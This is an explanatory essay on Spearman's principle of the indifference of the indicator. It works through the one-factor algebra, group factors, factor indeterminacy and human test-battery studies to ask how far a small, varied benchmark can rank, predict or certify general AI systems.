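# Spearman's indifference of the indicator: can a small, varied test measure a general AI system?

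## The problem of unlimited tasks and Spearman's answer

The indifference of the indicator is a principle of mental testing from Charles Spearman, an English psychologist who pioneered the statistical study of intelligence. He held that two tests measure a person's general ability equally well if they correlate equally highly with it, whatever their subject matter. Spearman had people in mind, mostly schoolchildren and students. His principle now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people can put almost any task into words and give it to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text), and no evaluator can try every task. If Spearman was right, and if his reasoning carries over from people to programs, evaluators can measure a model's general ability without doing so.

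### A finite test and an unlimited task space

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a system built for one job turns one specific kind of input into one kind of output, so an evaluator can define the inputs it will receive, such as chest X-rays, and test it on those. People can ask a general-purpose system to do an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody has written down. All these possible tasks make up its task space. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, covers a vanishingly small share of that space, however long it is.

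A test's small size would not be much of a problem by itself. A pollster can estimate the opinions of millions of voters from about a thousand of them because she can draw names at random from a register. No such list exists for the tasks a general AI system could be given. It is also unclear what drawing tasks at random would mean, because someone would first have to decide how much each kind of task should count. Translating poetry, for example, could count as one task, as one for every pair of languages, or as one for every poem. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as approximating an exhaustive test, which is impossible, with a sufficiently representative set of examples. Without a list of tasks or a way of weighting them, nobody can check whether a set is representative.

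Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of the problem for AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title alludes to a Sesame Street storybook in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks presented as measures of general ability resemble that museum. Two of the benchmarks they examine are samples of convenience. The makers of GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then rejected many because of licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, which left eight or nine. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, took its categories from an existing database of English words, and 45% of the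 images in its 2011 version came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would help.

They set aside general intelligence and discussed only claims of general skill in vision or in language. But their argument applies even more strongly to a system that handles both, along with many other tasks. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that benchmarks are too limited in scope to evaluate the generality of intelligence.

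The inference that a score is uninformative about tasks nobody has sampled assumes that doing well on one task carries no information about doing well on another. Whether it does is an empirical question, and psychologists had been working on it for a century before anyone asked it about language models.

### Correlation, the positive manifold and *g*

Suppose a class of thirty pupils has marks in French, English, arithmetic and music. The correlation between two subjects is a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely the pupils' standing in one matches their standing in the other. If the correlation between French and arithmetic is +1, the marks rise together in a perfect straight line. If it is 0, a straight-line rule is no help in guessing a pupil's arithmetic mark from her French mark. If it is −1, arithmetic marks fall in a perfect straight line as French marks rise, so the best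 pupils in French are the worst in arithmetic.

A correlation describes a population, so it can't be calculated for a single pupil. It also doesn't depend on the overall level of the marks, so if the French teacher takes ten marks off every pupil, every correlation stays the same.

Suppose every pair of subjects in the class correlates positively. When scores on different ability tests show this pattern across a population, psychologists call it the positive manifold. Spearman found it in 1904 among English schoolchildren. In his data, Classics and French correlated at 0.83. The lowest correlation was 0.40, between music and telling musical pitches apart, even though one would expect those two skills to go together.

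When every correlation is positive, a statistician can summarise what all the tests share as a single dimension, the general factor, or *g*. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with this factor. The psychologist Arthur Jensen's encyclopedia entry *General Intelligence Factor* (1984) suggests thinking of the loading as the test's correlation with an imaginary test that measured only *g*. In the school class, arithmetic might have a loading of 0.75 and music one of 0.65. French and English might correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, because both draw on a feel for language. A dimension like this, shared by only some of the tests, is a group factor. The specific factor of music is whatever remains in the music marks and appears in no other subject.

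"General" therefore has a different meaning here from its usual one in AI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that the psychological term describes correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities. A population of programs that can each do very little could show a strong general factor if the slightly more capable ones were better at everything. A population of language models is also unusual by psychological standards, since developers design each model to improve on its predecessors.

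### The principle and its proviso

Spearman stated the principle in *The Abilities of Man* (1927, p. 197) as a practical consequence of his finding that *g* enters into every kind of thinking he had examined. To show how much *g* a person has, he wrote, "any test will do just as well as any other", provided that its correlation with *g* is equally high. Silly stunts that meet this condition measure the same *g* as feats of logic. He thought this explained why the intelligence tests of his day agreed so well with one another, although their makers had worked from confused theories and built them in very different ways.

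The condition matters because loadings differ, and a tester has to measure them. In one investigation that Spearman reports, a reasoning test correlated with *g* at 0.94 and a test of naming opposites at only 0.37; in another, opposites reached 0.89. Loadings also change with the people tested. For what seem to have been similar tests, sentence completion had a loading of 0.88 among schoolchildren and 0.53 among university students, and following directions went from 0.86 to 0.45. Someone who gives a test to a new population therefore has to measure its loading again. A test's content also still matters, because it is related to the loading. Jensen notes in his entry that tests with high loadings tend to call for complex mental operations, such as grasping relationships and reasoning abstractly.

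Spearman's case for the universality of *g* rested on a survey of the whole range of cognition, and he admitted that the survey had large gaps. Existing tests had left self-awareness almost entirely untouched and had dealt very inadequately with the understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. A tester who relies on the indifference of the indicator can use a narrow set of tasks instead of covering all of cognition, but only because somebody else has already looked widely enough to establish that *g* is present throughout it.

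### Jensen and the open-ended domain

Seven decades later Jensen, in *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence* (1994), met the problem of unlimited tasks directly. He counts as an ability anything a person can do that satisfies three conditions. The person begins it consciously or voluntarily, which rules out reflexes. She can repeat it with better than chance consistency. And observers can agree on how well she did it, by accuracy or by time. Clearing a two-foot hurdle qualifies, and so does answering 35 to "5 × 7" or parking a car between two others. For a *mental* ability he adds that differences in sharpness of the senses, or in strength and dexterity, must account for only an insignificant part of the differences between people in the population. (Anyone who borrows these conditions for language models will have to reinterpret the first.)

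Jensen grants that the domain so defined is completely open-ended. The number of abilities is virtually infinite, and testers can go on inventing items for as long as their imagination lasts. He grants too that single items say little. Items picked at random from a large and diverse pool correlate with one another at about 0.10 on average, and even in carefully homogeneous tests the average seldom exceeds 0.20. Reliable scores come from adding items up: with a hundred items correlating at 0.20, about 96% of the variation in the total is consistent and the rest is error. (Jensen prints 0.99, but the Spearman–Brown formula that he refers to gives 0.96.)

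He also recognizes that researchers can't draw a random sample from all possible mental tests, because no such population exists. He answers that when they draw more or less random samples from the catalogue of existing tests, a general factor always appears, and it is very similar from one sample to the next as long as the tests are numerous and varied enough. He treats the *g* from any one battery (a set of tests given to the same people) as an estimate of a true *g*, much as a single weighing estimates a true weight.

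The word "existing" limits this argument. Psychologists wrote the tests in the catalogue, and tests that agree with each other may share the same omissions, as Spearman's remarks about self-awareness suggest. In Jensen's favour, he reports finding no two mental abilities that are consistently uncorrelated or negatively correlated in a large, unrestricted sample of people, and his conditions don't guarantee that result. He does allow himself several ways to explain away apparent exceptions, including measurement error, too narrow a range of ability in the sample, and items that were never mental abilities.

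### The reply, step by step

Put together from Spearman and Jensen, the reply to the sceptic runs as follows.

1. The task space is unlimited, and nobody can draw a random sample from it.
2. Across the population under test, performance on each task in that space correlates positively with performance on the others, and one general factor summarises what they share.
3. How well a test ranks the population on that factor depends on its loading, whatever its content.
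4. In a varied battery the general part of each test adds up while the group and specific parts largely cancel, so the composite score (the sum or average of the test scores) follows the general factor more closely than a typical single test does.
5. Therefore any two varied batteries whose composite scores correlate equally highly with the general factor will rank the population on it equally well, and covering more of the task space adds nothing for that purpose.

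The argument starts from the sceptic's own point, and task-specific influences tend to cancel, by algebra, when scores on varied tasks are combined. But the claim that the correlations extend to untried tasks needs evidence. The cause of the correlations also matters. Godfrey Thomson, and later the proponents of a theory called mutualism, accepted the positive manifold (the finding that scores on different mental tests correlate positively) but explained it without a single underlying ability. Their explanations give less reason to expect the same factor in unfamiliar tasks.

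For language models, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on AI evaluation, objects that the benchmarks in such analyses have too little coverage and diversity to represent the whole task space, and that Epoch AI's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. If that is correct, current benchmarks are not as varied as Spearman's argument requires.

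### Three things a tester may want

A test can be used to rank systems by general ability, to predict a system's score on an untested task, or to certify that a system can do a given task. Evidence that supports a varied test for one of these aims may not support it for the others, so the test has to be judged against all three, for both humans and machines.

Spearman's principle is about ranking, so the most direct evidence against it here would be rankings that change with the choice of tasks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites a "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the tasks can substantially reorder the methods being compared. The hypothesis and Spearman's principle can both be true, because when systems are close together on the general factor, the specific factors of a few tests may be enough to decide their order.

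Predicting performance on a particular task takes more than an estimate of general ability. To predict a pupil's geography mark, a teacher also needs to know the loading of geography, and for a task that nobody has tried, the loading is unknown. Group factors also make prediction harder. The psychologist Ackerman (2022), in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, allows that the principle may hold for estimating *g* but calls it silly to extend it to real-world assessment. He argues that a good mathematics test predicts achievement in science and engineering better than a good verbal test does, even when the two correlate equally with general ability. He also reports a study of 335 college students in which the verbal half of a Wechsler intelligence test correlated with grades at 0.45 and the non-verbal half at 0.24. This comparison is weaker support because nobody had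 matched the halves for their loadings.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make a similar complaint about AI in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that the notion of intelligence behind puzzle tests for language models fails to predict how well the models answer questions, summarise or write code, and that evaluators should assess generality across tasks instead. Spearman could have answered that the puzzles may have low loadings among language models. That would be a fair answer, but it would not help anyone who had already used the puzzles to make a prediction.

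Certification is the use that the principle supports least. Correlations ignore the overall level of performance, so the top-ranked system in a population may still be unable to do the job. The standard also varies with the job. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who says that 80% accuracy might be enough for telling irises apart, but that one would want perhaps 99% for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. A model's rank doesn't show whether it meets either standard, so a model meant to identify edible mushrooms has to be tested on mushrooms.

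## Spearman's one-factor model: why varied tests should agree

If a single factor accounts for the correlations between tests, a little algebra shows that two varied batteries will rank people alike. The same algebra shows why a battery's variety matters more than its length, and why performance on some tasks is hard to predict even from perfect knowledge of a person's general ability.

### The equation

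Start by putting every test on the same scale. Subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that the average becomes 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) becomes 1. In modern notation, Spearman's model of a pupil's standardised score on test 1 is then

z₁ = λ₁g + u₁

Here *g* is the pupil's standing on the general factor, λ₁ (lambda) is the test's loading, and u₁ is the specific part of the score plus any measurement error. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another. For example, if a pupil does well in French for reasons specific to French, those reasons do not help the pupil in music.

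For standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the average, over all pupils, of one score times the other. Multiplying λ₁g + u₁ by λ₂g + u₂ gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part and average out to zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂g², and since g² averages 1,

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings, whatever the tests are about. A test with a loading of 0.9 and one with a loading of 0.5 correlate at 0.45, whether the tests cover French and Latin or French and music.

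### The school data of 1904

*General Intelligence*, Spearman's 1904 paper, contains a table of correlations that can be used to check this. The data came from 33 boys at a preparatory school. Four of the six measures were the boys' places in school subjects, adjusted for age. One of these, "English", covered all the lessons taught in English, including history, geography and scripture. The other two measures were musical ability and the ability to tell two pitches apart, for which Spearman kept only the 22 boys taking music lessons.

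The table shows Spearman's observed correlations below the diagonal. The loadings in the bottom row come from a modern factor analysis of his figures, and the numbers above the diagonal are the products of those loadings.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
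| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.43 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |
| Loading | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The product of each pair of tests' loadings is within 0.06 of their observed correlation, and the average gap is 0.02. Even music and pitch correlate slightly less than the product of their loadings.

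The fit is informative because six loadings have to reproduce fifteen correlations. Music's loading, for example, can be calculated from three correlations. The square of the loading is music's correlation with Classics times its correlation with French, divided by the correlation between Classics and French: 0.63 × 0.57 / 0.83 = 0.43. The loading is therefore 0.66. Using English and mathematics instead gives 0.64.

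In the 1920s Spearman turned this redundancy into a formal check, the tetrad difference. Take any four tests, split them into two pairs and multiply the two correlations, then do the same with a different split. If there is only one factor, both products equal all four loadings multiplied together, so the difference between them is zero. For Classics, English, pitch and music,

0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54 = −0.004

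A positive manifold doesn't guarantee that tetrad differences vanish. Suppose two language tests correlate at 0.8, two mathematics tests also correlate at 0.8, and each language test correlates with each mathematics test at 0.3. All the correlations are positive, but one tetrad difference is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55. Schonemann (1992) therefore counts vanishing tetrads as a prediction that data could have contradicted.

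The largest of the 45 tetrad differences in the school table is 0.11, for French, English, mathematics and pitch. This might be due to chance, but the sample is too small to tell. Spearman put the probable error (the margin that half of all chance errors stay within) of the music correlations at about 0.03, but the usual modern formula gives about 0.12 for a correlation of 0.40 among 22 boys. The table illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it.

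### From single tests to batteries

Spearman was already comparing groups of tests in 1904. He divided the average correlation between two groups by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each. If the groups have only *g* in common, and nothing else connects the tests within each group, this ratio should be close to 1. For music and pitch against the four school subjects, it was 1.04. A second formula gave 0.96, and he averaged the two. Across twelve pairs of groups he picked at random, the mean was 1.00, with an average deviation of 0.05.

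To convince doubters, Spearman tried the method on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman each shot at a target made of numbered horizontal bands, aiming at the same series of numbers. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1.00, so the method correctly showed that both had aimed at the same bands, although one was a much better shot.

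This calculation removes error on paper. A tester who wants to rank actual people has to reduce it by adding up scores. Suppose a battery has *n* tests, all with loading λ. The total then contains nλg, which has a variance of n²λ². The specific parts are unrelated to one another, so their variances just add up, to n(1 − λ²). The share of the total's variance that comes from *g* is

n²λ² / (n²λ² + n(1 − λ²)) = nλ² / (1 + (n − 1)λ²)

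This share is the squared correlation between the composite score and *g*. It is also the unsquared correlation between the composite scores of two separate batteries of *n* such tests, because the two composites have only *g* in common.

With a loading of 0.7, the formula gives 0.83 for five tests, 0.91 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Two twenty-test batteries with no tests in common should therefore correlate at 0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, two such batteries will still rank a random pair of people in opposite orders about one time in ten, and two five-test batteries will do so about one time in five. Most of these reversals involve people whose scores are close.

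McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, gives a more general version of the formula, coefficient omega, which allows the loadings to differ. For Spearman's six measures, omega is 0.91. Spearman's proviso about equal loadings also matters because the number of tests needed depends on their loadings. It takes thirteen tests with a loading of 0.5 to measure *g* as well as one test with a loading of 0.9.

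### A factor and a first principal component

Researchers often use the first principal component, PC1, in place of the general factor. The two usually rank people almost identically, but they are defined differently. Factor analysis divides the variance of each test into a shared and an unshared part, and fits loadings to the correlations between different tests. Principal component analysis doesn't separate these parts, so PC1, the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance (for weights of a fixed overall size), includes variance from the tests' specific parts and their errors.

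PC1 therefore makes a battery look more unified than it is. In Spearman's school data, PC1 accounts for 68% of the variance and the general factor for 63%. For five tests with loadings of 0.7, the figures are 59% and 49%. With twenty such tests, the figures are almost equal, at 52% and 49%. Even if five tests didn't correlate at all, PC1 would account for 20% of their variance.

The encyclopedia entry *Factor Analysis* (2004) adds that components are artefacts of the variables used to compute them, so a different set of tests has different components. Different sets of tests can, however, share the same common factor. Spearman's principle depends on this, because two batteries can measure the same thing only if that thing isn't specific to either battery. PC1 does have one practical advantage, since a researcher can calculate it exactly from the scores but can only estimate *g*.

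### Why variety matters more than number

Spearman limited his 1904 theorem to branches of study that are "at all dissimilar" because he had already found an exception. Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated at 0.66, and French prose and French dictation at 0.71. The Latin papers correlated with the French ones at 0.59. Dividing as before gives 0.86, which is less than 1. He concluded that each pair of papers shared something the other pair lacked, that is, a group factor.

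Such factors turned out to be common. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, recounts how Cyril Burt, Godfrey Thomson and Louis Thurstone showed that tests fall into groups, and how later researchers put Spearman's *g* back at the top of a hierarchy, above the group factors. Schonemann objects that Spearman's bold hypothesis became impossible to refute, since whenever one factor failed to fit, researchers could add another. This is a fair objection to the claim that a single factor explains everything, but the practical question of how well a battery measures *g* when group factors exist still has a definite answer.

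Suppose every test has a loading of 0.6 on *g* and of 0.5 on the group factor of its own domain, such as verbal or spatial ability. The remaining 39% of its variance is specific. In a long battery from one domain the specific parts average out, but the group factor doesn't, because every test contains it. The average score approaches 0.6g + 0.5G, where *G* is the group factor. Its variance is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so its correlation with *g* can't rise above 0.6/√0.61 = 0.77, however many tests the battery has. If the tester spreads the tests evenly over *k* domains, the group factors begin to cancel too, and the ceiling becomes

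0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.25/k)

| Domains in the battery | Correlation with *g*, ten tests in all | Correlation with *g*, endless tests | Correlation between two endless batteries with no domain in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Three tests from three different domains reach 0.79, which is more than any number of tests from a single domain can.

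Two batteries can also agree closely without measuring *g* well. Two infinitely long batteries from the *same* domain would correlate perfectly with each other but only 0.77 with *g*. If most AI benchmarks test reasoning and mathematics, as critics of such analyses say, some of their agreement comes from those shared domains rather than from *g*.

The usual reliability figures also hide this problem, because they include variance from group factors as well as from *g*. Psychologists therefore use omega hierarchical, the share of a composite's variance that comes from *g* alone. In this example, ten tests from one domain have a reliability of 0.94 but an omega hierarchical of only 0.55. Ten tests spread over five domains have a slightly lower reliability, 0.91, but an omega hierarchical of 0.80, so a tester who chose by reliability would pick the worse measure of *g*.

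The example assumes that the group factors are unrelated and that every domain has the same loading on *g*. It also assumes that the tester knows which tests belong to which domain. With real batteries, researchers have to work this out from the correlations, because two tests with different names may draw on the same group factor.

### What *g* leaves out of a single task

If a tester knew everyone's *g* exactly, her predictions of performance on a task with a loading of 0.6 would correlate with the results at 0.6 and explain 36% of the variance. Given two people chosen at random, she would pick the better performer about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A larger battery wouldn't help her, because it would only give her a better estimate of *g*, which she already knows.

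This algebra underlies Ackerman's objection that a mathematics test predicts scientific achievement better than an equally *g*-loaded verbal test. Citing Brunswik symmetry, he argues that the best predictor matches the criterion (the performance one wants to predict) in both breadth and content, unless the criterion is extremely broad. In the example with group factors, two tests from the same domain correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61, so one test from the right domain predicts the task slightly better than perfect knowledge of *g* does. The combined score on a long series of such tests would correlate with the task at 0.78.

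Ackerman reports a study that fits this pattern. Among 30 students at the University of Arizona, the verbal half of a Wechsler intelligence test correlated with grades at 0.36 and the non-verbal half at 0.12. The full test correlated at 0.35, so the extra breadth added nothing. He considers the result only suggestive because the sample was so small.

His wording also allows the reply that specific abilities and group factors cancel in an extremely broad criterion, just as they do in a battery. If the criterion is average performance over a great many tasks from ten domains, with the same loadings as before, perfect knowledge of *g* would correlate 0.97 with it. An endless battery from five entirely different domains would still correlate 0.91 with it, and one from a single different domain 0.74. This kind of criterion suits someone who wants to know how a person or a language model will do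 on average across many kinds of unfamiliar work. A hospital that wants discharge letters summarised should test that task directly, because its criterion is narrow.

In 1904, Spearman distinguished measuring general intelligence from judging fitness for a particular post. Critics of public examinations had complained that marks in Greek syntax were no evidence of a man's fitness to command troops. Spearman proposed first to measure how accurately each examination indicated general intelligence, and then to establish how much general intelligence mattered for the post compared with other qualities, including any specific abilities the post required. Indifference of the indicator applies only to the first step.

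### Can a sample of tasks converge on one factor?

A finite battery of tests doesn't determine a person's *g*, although the algebra so far has treated it as a definite quantity. Spearman's six measures give six scores for each boy, but the model has seven unknowns for him, namely *g* and six specific parts. Many sets of *g* scores therefore fit the data equally well. McDonald traces this point to Edwin Wilson's 1928 review of Spearman's book, and reports that Spearman answered a year later by appealing to an infinite domain of tests.

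Louis Guttman later calculated how much the rival sets of scores could differ. If ρ² is the squared correlation between *g* and the best weighted sum of the test scores, the two most dissimilar sets correlate at 2ρ² − 1. This correlation is only 0.14 for four tests with loadings of 0.5, but it rises to 0.90 for twenty tests with loadings of 0.7 and approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. An endless series of tests leaves only one possible factor, so Spearman's answer seems to work.

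It works for the series as a whole. But Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, proved that the original tests don't determine which series to use. Two endless series of additional tests can each fit a single factor together with the original tests, yet lead to different factors. McDonald and Mulaik gave an equivalent treatment in 1979. So what a small battery measures depends partly on which larger collection of tests the tester considers it a sample of.

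In a numerical example that McDonald takes from Thomson, two new tests each fit an existing one-factor battery, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4. If the battery's factor is all the two tests share, they should correlate with each other at 0.32. But their separate fits are compatible with any correlation between them from −0.23 to 0.87. Evidence that each new test correlates with the old battery therefore doesn't show that the new tests have only *g* in common, and checking this requires giving both to the same people.

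McDonald also describes how two extensions might diverge in practice. A psychologist with a short anxiety questionnaire could lengthen it with items about feeling anxious when alone, or with items about feeling anxious in a crowd. Both sets belong with the original, but they also measure extraversion, in opposite directions. He says he doesn't know how to deliberately write tests that would produce the most extreme divergence, so how often it happens is an open question.

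McDonald concludes that the tester must specify the domain in advance, with a rule for which items belong to it, and that the items must fit a single factor. The factor is then the score a person would approach as the test grew endlessly longer. As a rough check, the tester can try to think of another item of the same kind. Someone writing questions on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies runs out after nine, though Haydn's 104 may be enough to treat as unlimited. Vocabulary and arithmetic supply practically endless items, but McDonald expects analysis to reveal more than one dimension even there. He says researchers must be prepared to find that no suitable domain exists.

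Mulaik (1981), in *A Note on Sufficient Conditions that a Common Factor will be Determinate*, proved that an unlimited supply of suitable variables can determine a given factor even when there are several, under conditions that keep the factors distinct. In the earlier example, 0.25/k shrinks towards zero as the number of domains grows, so the correlation between the battery's average score and *g* approaches 1, but only if no single domain keeps a fixed share of the tests. If half of all tests come from one domain however long the battery becomes, the correlation cannot exceed 0.92. If nine tenths do, it cannot exceed 0.80.

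An unlimited task space may not satisfy all of these conditions. It has plenty of items, but translating a poem and planning a factory's night shifts are "of the same kind" only in the sense that someone might ask for both. Jensen's conditions for a mental ability provide a rule for which tasks to include, but the rule is very loose and gives the tasks no weights. Two evaluators could both follow it, keep adding tasks indefinitely and arrive at different composites, because one wrote mostly programming problems and the other mostly conversations. Whether one dimension dominates is an empirical question, and no finite sample can settle it for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

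The task space as a whole therefore fails McDonald's first condition, and nobody can establish that it meets the second. A tester can still apply Spearman's reasoning to a narrower domain with a stated rule, such as written questions that a specialist could answer and mark within an hour. She can write new questions under that rule, give them to the same people or models as the old ones, and check whether the correlations match the products of the loadings. If they do, she has good reason to expect further questions from that domain to produce much the same ranking, but the result doesn't justify expecting the same of tasks outside it.

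## Human test batteries compared: how far the choice of tests matters

Mulaik and McDonald's proof does not rule out two coherent batteries measuring different general factors. Giving both to the same people can show whether they do. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) did this in *Just one g* with three independently developed batteries, and found that the general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These correlations strongly support Spearman, but they are between estimated factors, and the scores that people actually receive from different batteries agree much less well.

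### Three batteries and 436 adults

The participants came from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which gave separated twins, and many of their spouses and relatives, a week of psychological and medical tests. They were 18 to 79 years old, and their education ranged from less than high school to postgraduate study. Their IQs had a standard deviation of 19.8 points, compared with the usual 15, and a wide spread of ability tends to raise correlations.

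Hakstian and Cattell had designed the Comprehensive Ability Battery to measure a broad range of abilities known from earlier research. It supplied 14 scores, in areas such as fractions and square roots, spelling, proverbs, anagrams and memory for digits. The Hawaii Battery came from a study of how far relatives resemble each other in ability. With some additions, it had 17 tests, including rotating shapes mentally, working out relationships in a family tree, thinking of unusual uses for objects, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the figure that continues a pattern. The third battery, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, has 11 tests, including defining words aloud, copying designs with blocks and putting pictures in order. An examiner gives it to one person at a time, and most answers are free responses, whereas the other two batteries relied heavily on multiple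 choice.

Johnson and colleagues first looked for group factors within each battery and found five each in the Comprehensive Ability Battery and the Hawaii Battery, and three in the Wechsler. For each battery, they then fitted a general factor to account for the correlations between its group factors. Finally, they combined the three models and estimated how strongly the three general factors correlated, using the values that best reproduced the correlations among all 42 tests. As a check, they replaced the three general factors with a single shared one, and the model fitted about equally well.

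The general factor stayed the same across the batteries, but the choice of tests determined which group factors appeared. The Hawaii Battery had no distinct verbal factor because only two of its tests were mainly verbal, and the Comprehensive Ability Battery had no distinct spatial factor.

### Why factors agree better than scores

The *g* factors from two batteries can correlate at 1.00 even when the batteries' scores differ considerably. Suppose each battery has ten tests spread over five domains, with the loadings used earlier (0.6 on *g* and 0.5 on a group factor), and the two batteries have no domain in common. Each composite score then correlates with *g* at 0.895, so the two composites correlate with each other at 0.895 × 0.895 = 0.80. A factor model uses the correlations between single tests to estimate how much the group and specific factors lower this correlation, and corrects for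 their effect, which gives 0.80 / (0.895 × 0.895) = 1. People who take the tests receive composite scores rather than factors, so the correlation between their results on the two batteries is 0.80.

Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, measured both kinds of agreement in five samples of children. Each child had taken at least two of six widely used intelligence tests.

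| Tests compared | Children | Correlation between general factors |
|---|---|---|
| Differential Ability Scales II and Wechsler IV | 200 | 0.97 |
| Wechsler III and Woodcock–Johnson III | 150 | 0.95 |
| Woodcock–Johnson III and Differential Ability Scales | 135 | 1.00 |
| Kaufman II and Wechsler III | 116 | 0.89 |
| Kaufman II and Woodcock–Johnson III | 83 | 0.92 |

The average was 0.95, but the children's actual IQs on the same pairs of tests had an average correlation of only 0.76. Floyd, Clark and Shadish had reported a similar figure, 0.78, from four of the five samples in 2008. Correcting for measurement error closed only part of the gap, raising the average from 0.76 to 0.82. Floyd and colleagues attribute the rest to the mix of tests behind each IQ, which gives some group factors more weight than others.

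The choice of test matters a lot for an individual child. If two IQ tests have the same average and the usual standard deviation of 15 points, and correlate at 0.76, about a third of children will have scores that differ by more than 10 points, and about one in seven will have scores that differ by more than 15. In more than one in five randomly chosen pairs of children, the child who scores higher on one test will score lower on the other.

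Floyd and colleagues also suspect that the near-perfect correlations in the Minnesota study are slightly too high. If two batteries both contain memory tests, people with good memories will tend to do well on both. Unless the model links the two memory factors directly, this agreement raises the estimated correlation between the general factors. When Floyd's team left such links out of their own models, the correlations between general factors were inflated. Johnson's team had anticipated a similar problem and say that the correlations did not fall when they let tests load on the factors of other batteries, though they give no figures. Even if the true value is nearer 0.95 than 1.00, the general factors of broad batteries are very nearly the same, and more accuracy is lost in using a score to estimate the factor.

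### How varied is varied enough?

Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen who had taken five batteries. This was a harder test of the principle because the men were similar in age and had a somewhat narrower range of ability, and their batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The general factors from four of the five batteries correlated with one another at 0.95 or more.

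The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar tasks that involve reasoning about patterns of figures. Its general factor correlated with the others at about 0.85 on average, and the lowest correlation was 0.77. A factor model can account for the lower reliability of a battery with only four tests, but it can't make up for a lack of variety. If every task is a matrix puzzle, the model can't separate general ability from skill at matrix puzzles, so its "general" factor contains both.

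A "varied" battery therefore has to draw on several different group factors. It does not have to cover all of them, since the seamen's other batteries agreed closely despite having so few verbal tests. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) reports that the 2008 team thought a battery probably needs both verbal and figural content.

The mix of tests also affects the loadings, which a tester needs to know before applying Spearman's proviso. Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009), in *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, studied this effect using scores from 1,409 adults aged 20 to 39 on the Woodcock–Johnson III. They set aside seven "probe" tests, randomly divided the remaining 39 measures into five batteries of seven or eight, and added each probe to each battery in turn to see how its loading changed.

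Some probes had nearly the same loading in every battery. Concept Formation, a reasoning test, had loadings between 0.69 and 0.73 in all five. Visual Matching, a test of speed, had a loading of 0.70 in one battery and between 0.45 and 0.61 in the other four. The battery that gave it the high loading happened to contain four other tests of speed, so its "general" factor was partly a speed factor. In batteries cut down to two tests, the loading of Visual Matching ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, and that of a spatial test from 0.47 to 0.84.

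Floyd and colleagues concluded that loadings are highly dependable when researchers choose their tests thoughtfully and avoid principal components, which inflated the loadings in batteries of every size. About 43% of their measures tested verbal knowledge, reading or writing, a bias they acknowledge random selection could not remove. This may explain why the verbal probe had the highest loadings. Major repeated the analysis with the more diverse Minnesota tests but concluded that a single factor taken from a small battery estimates *g* too inaccurately for theoretical research.

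A harder comparison is between intelligence tests and tests of what children have learned at school. In *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?*, Kaufman, Reynolds and colleagues (2012) studied two large American samples, of 2,520 and 4,969 people, most of them of school age. They fitted one general factor to the cognitive tests and another to tests of reading, writing and mathematics. The two factors correlated at 0.83 on average, ranging from 0.77 to 0.94 across age groups.

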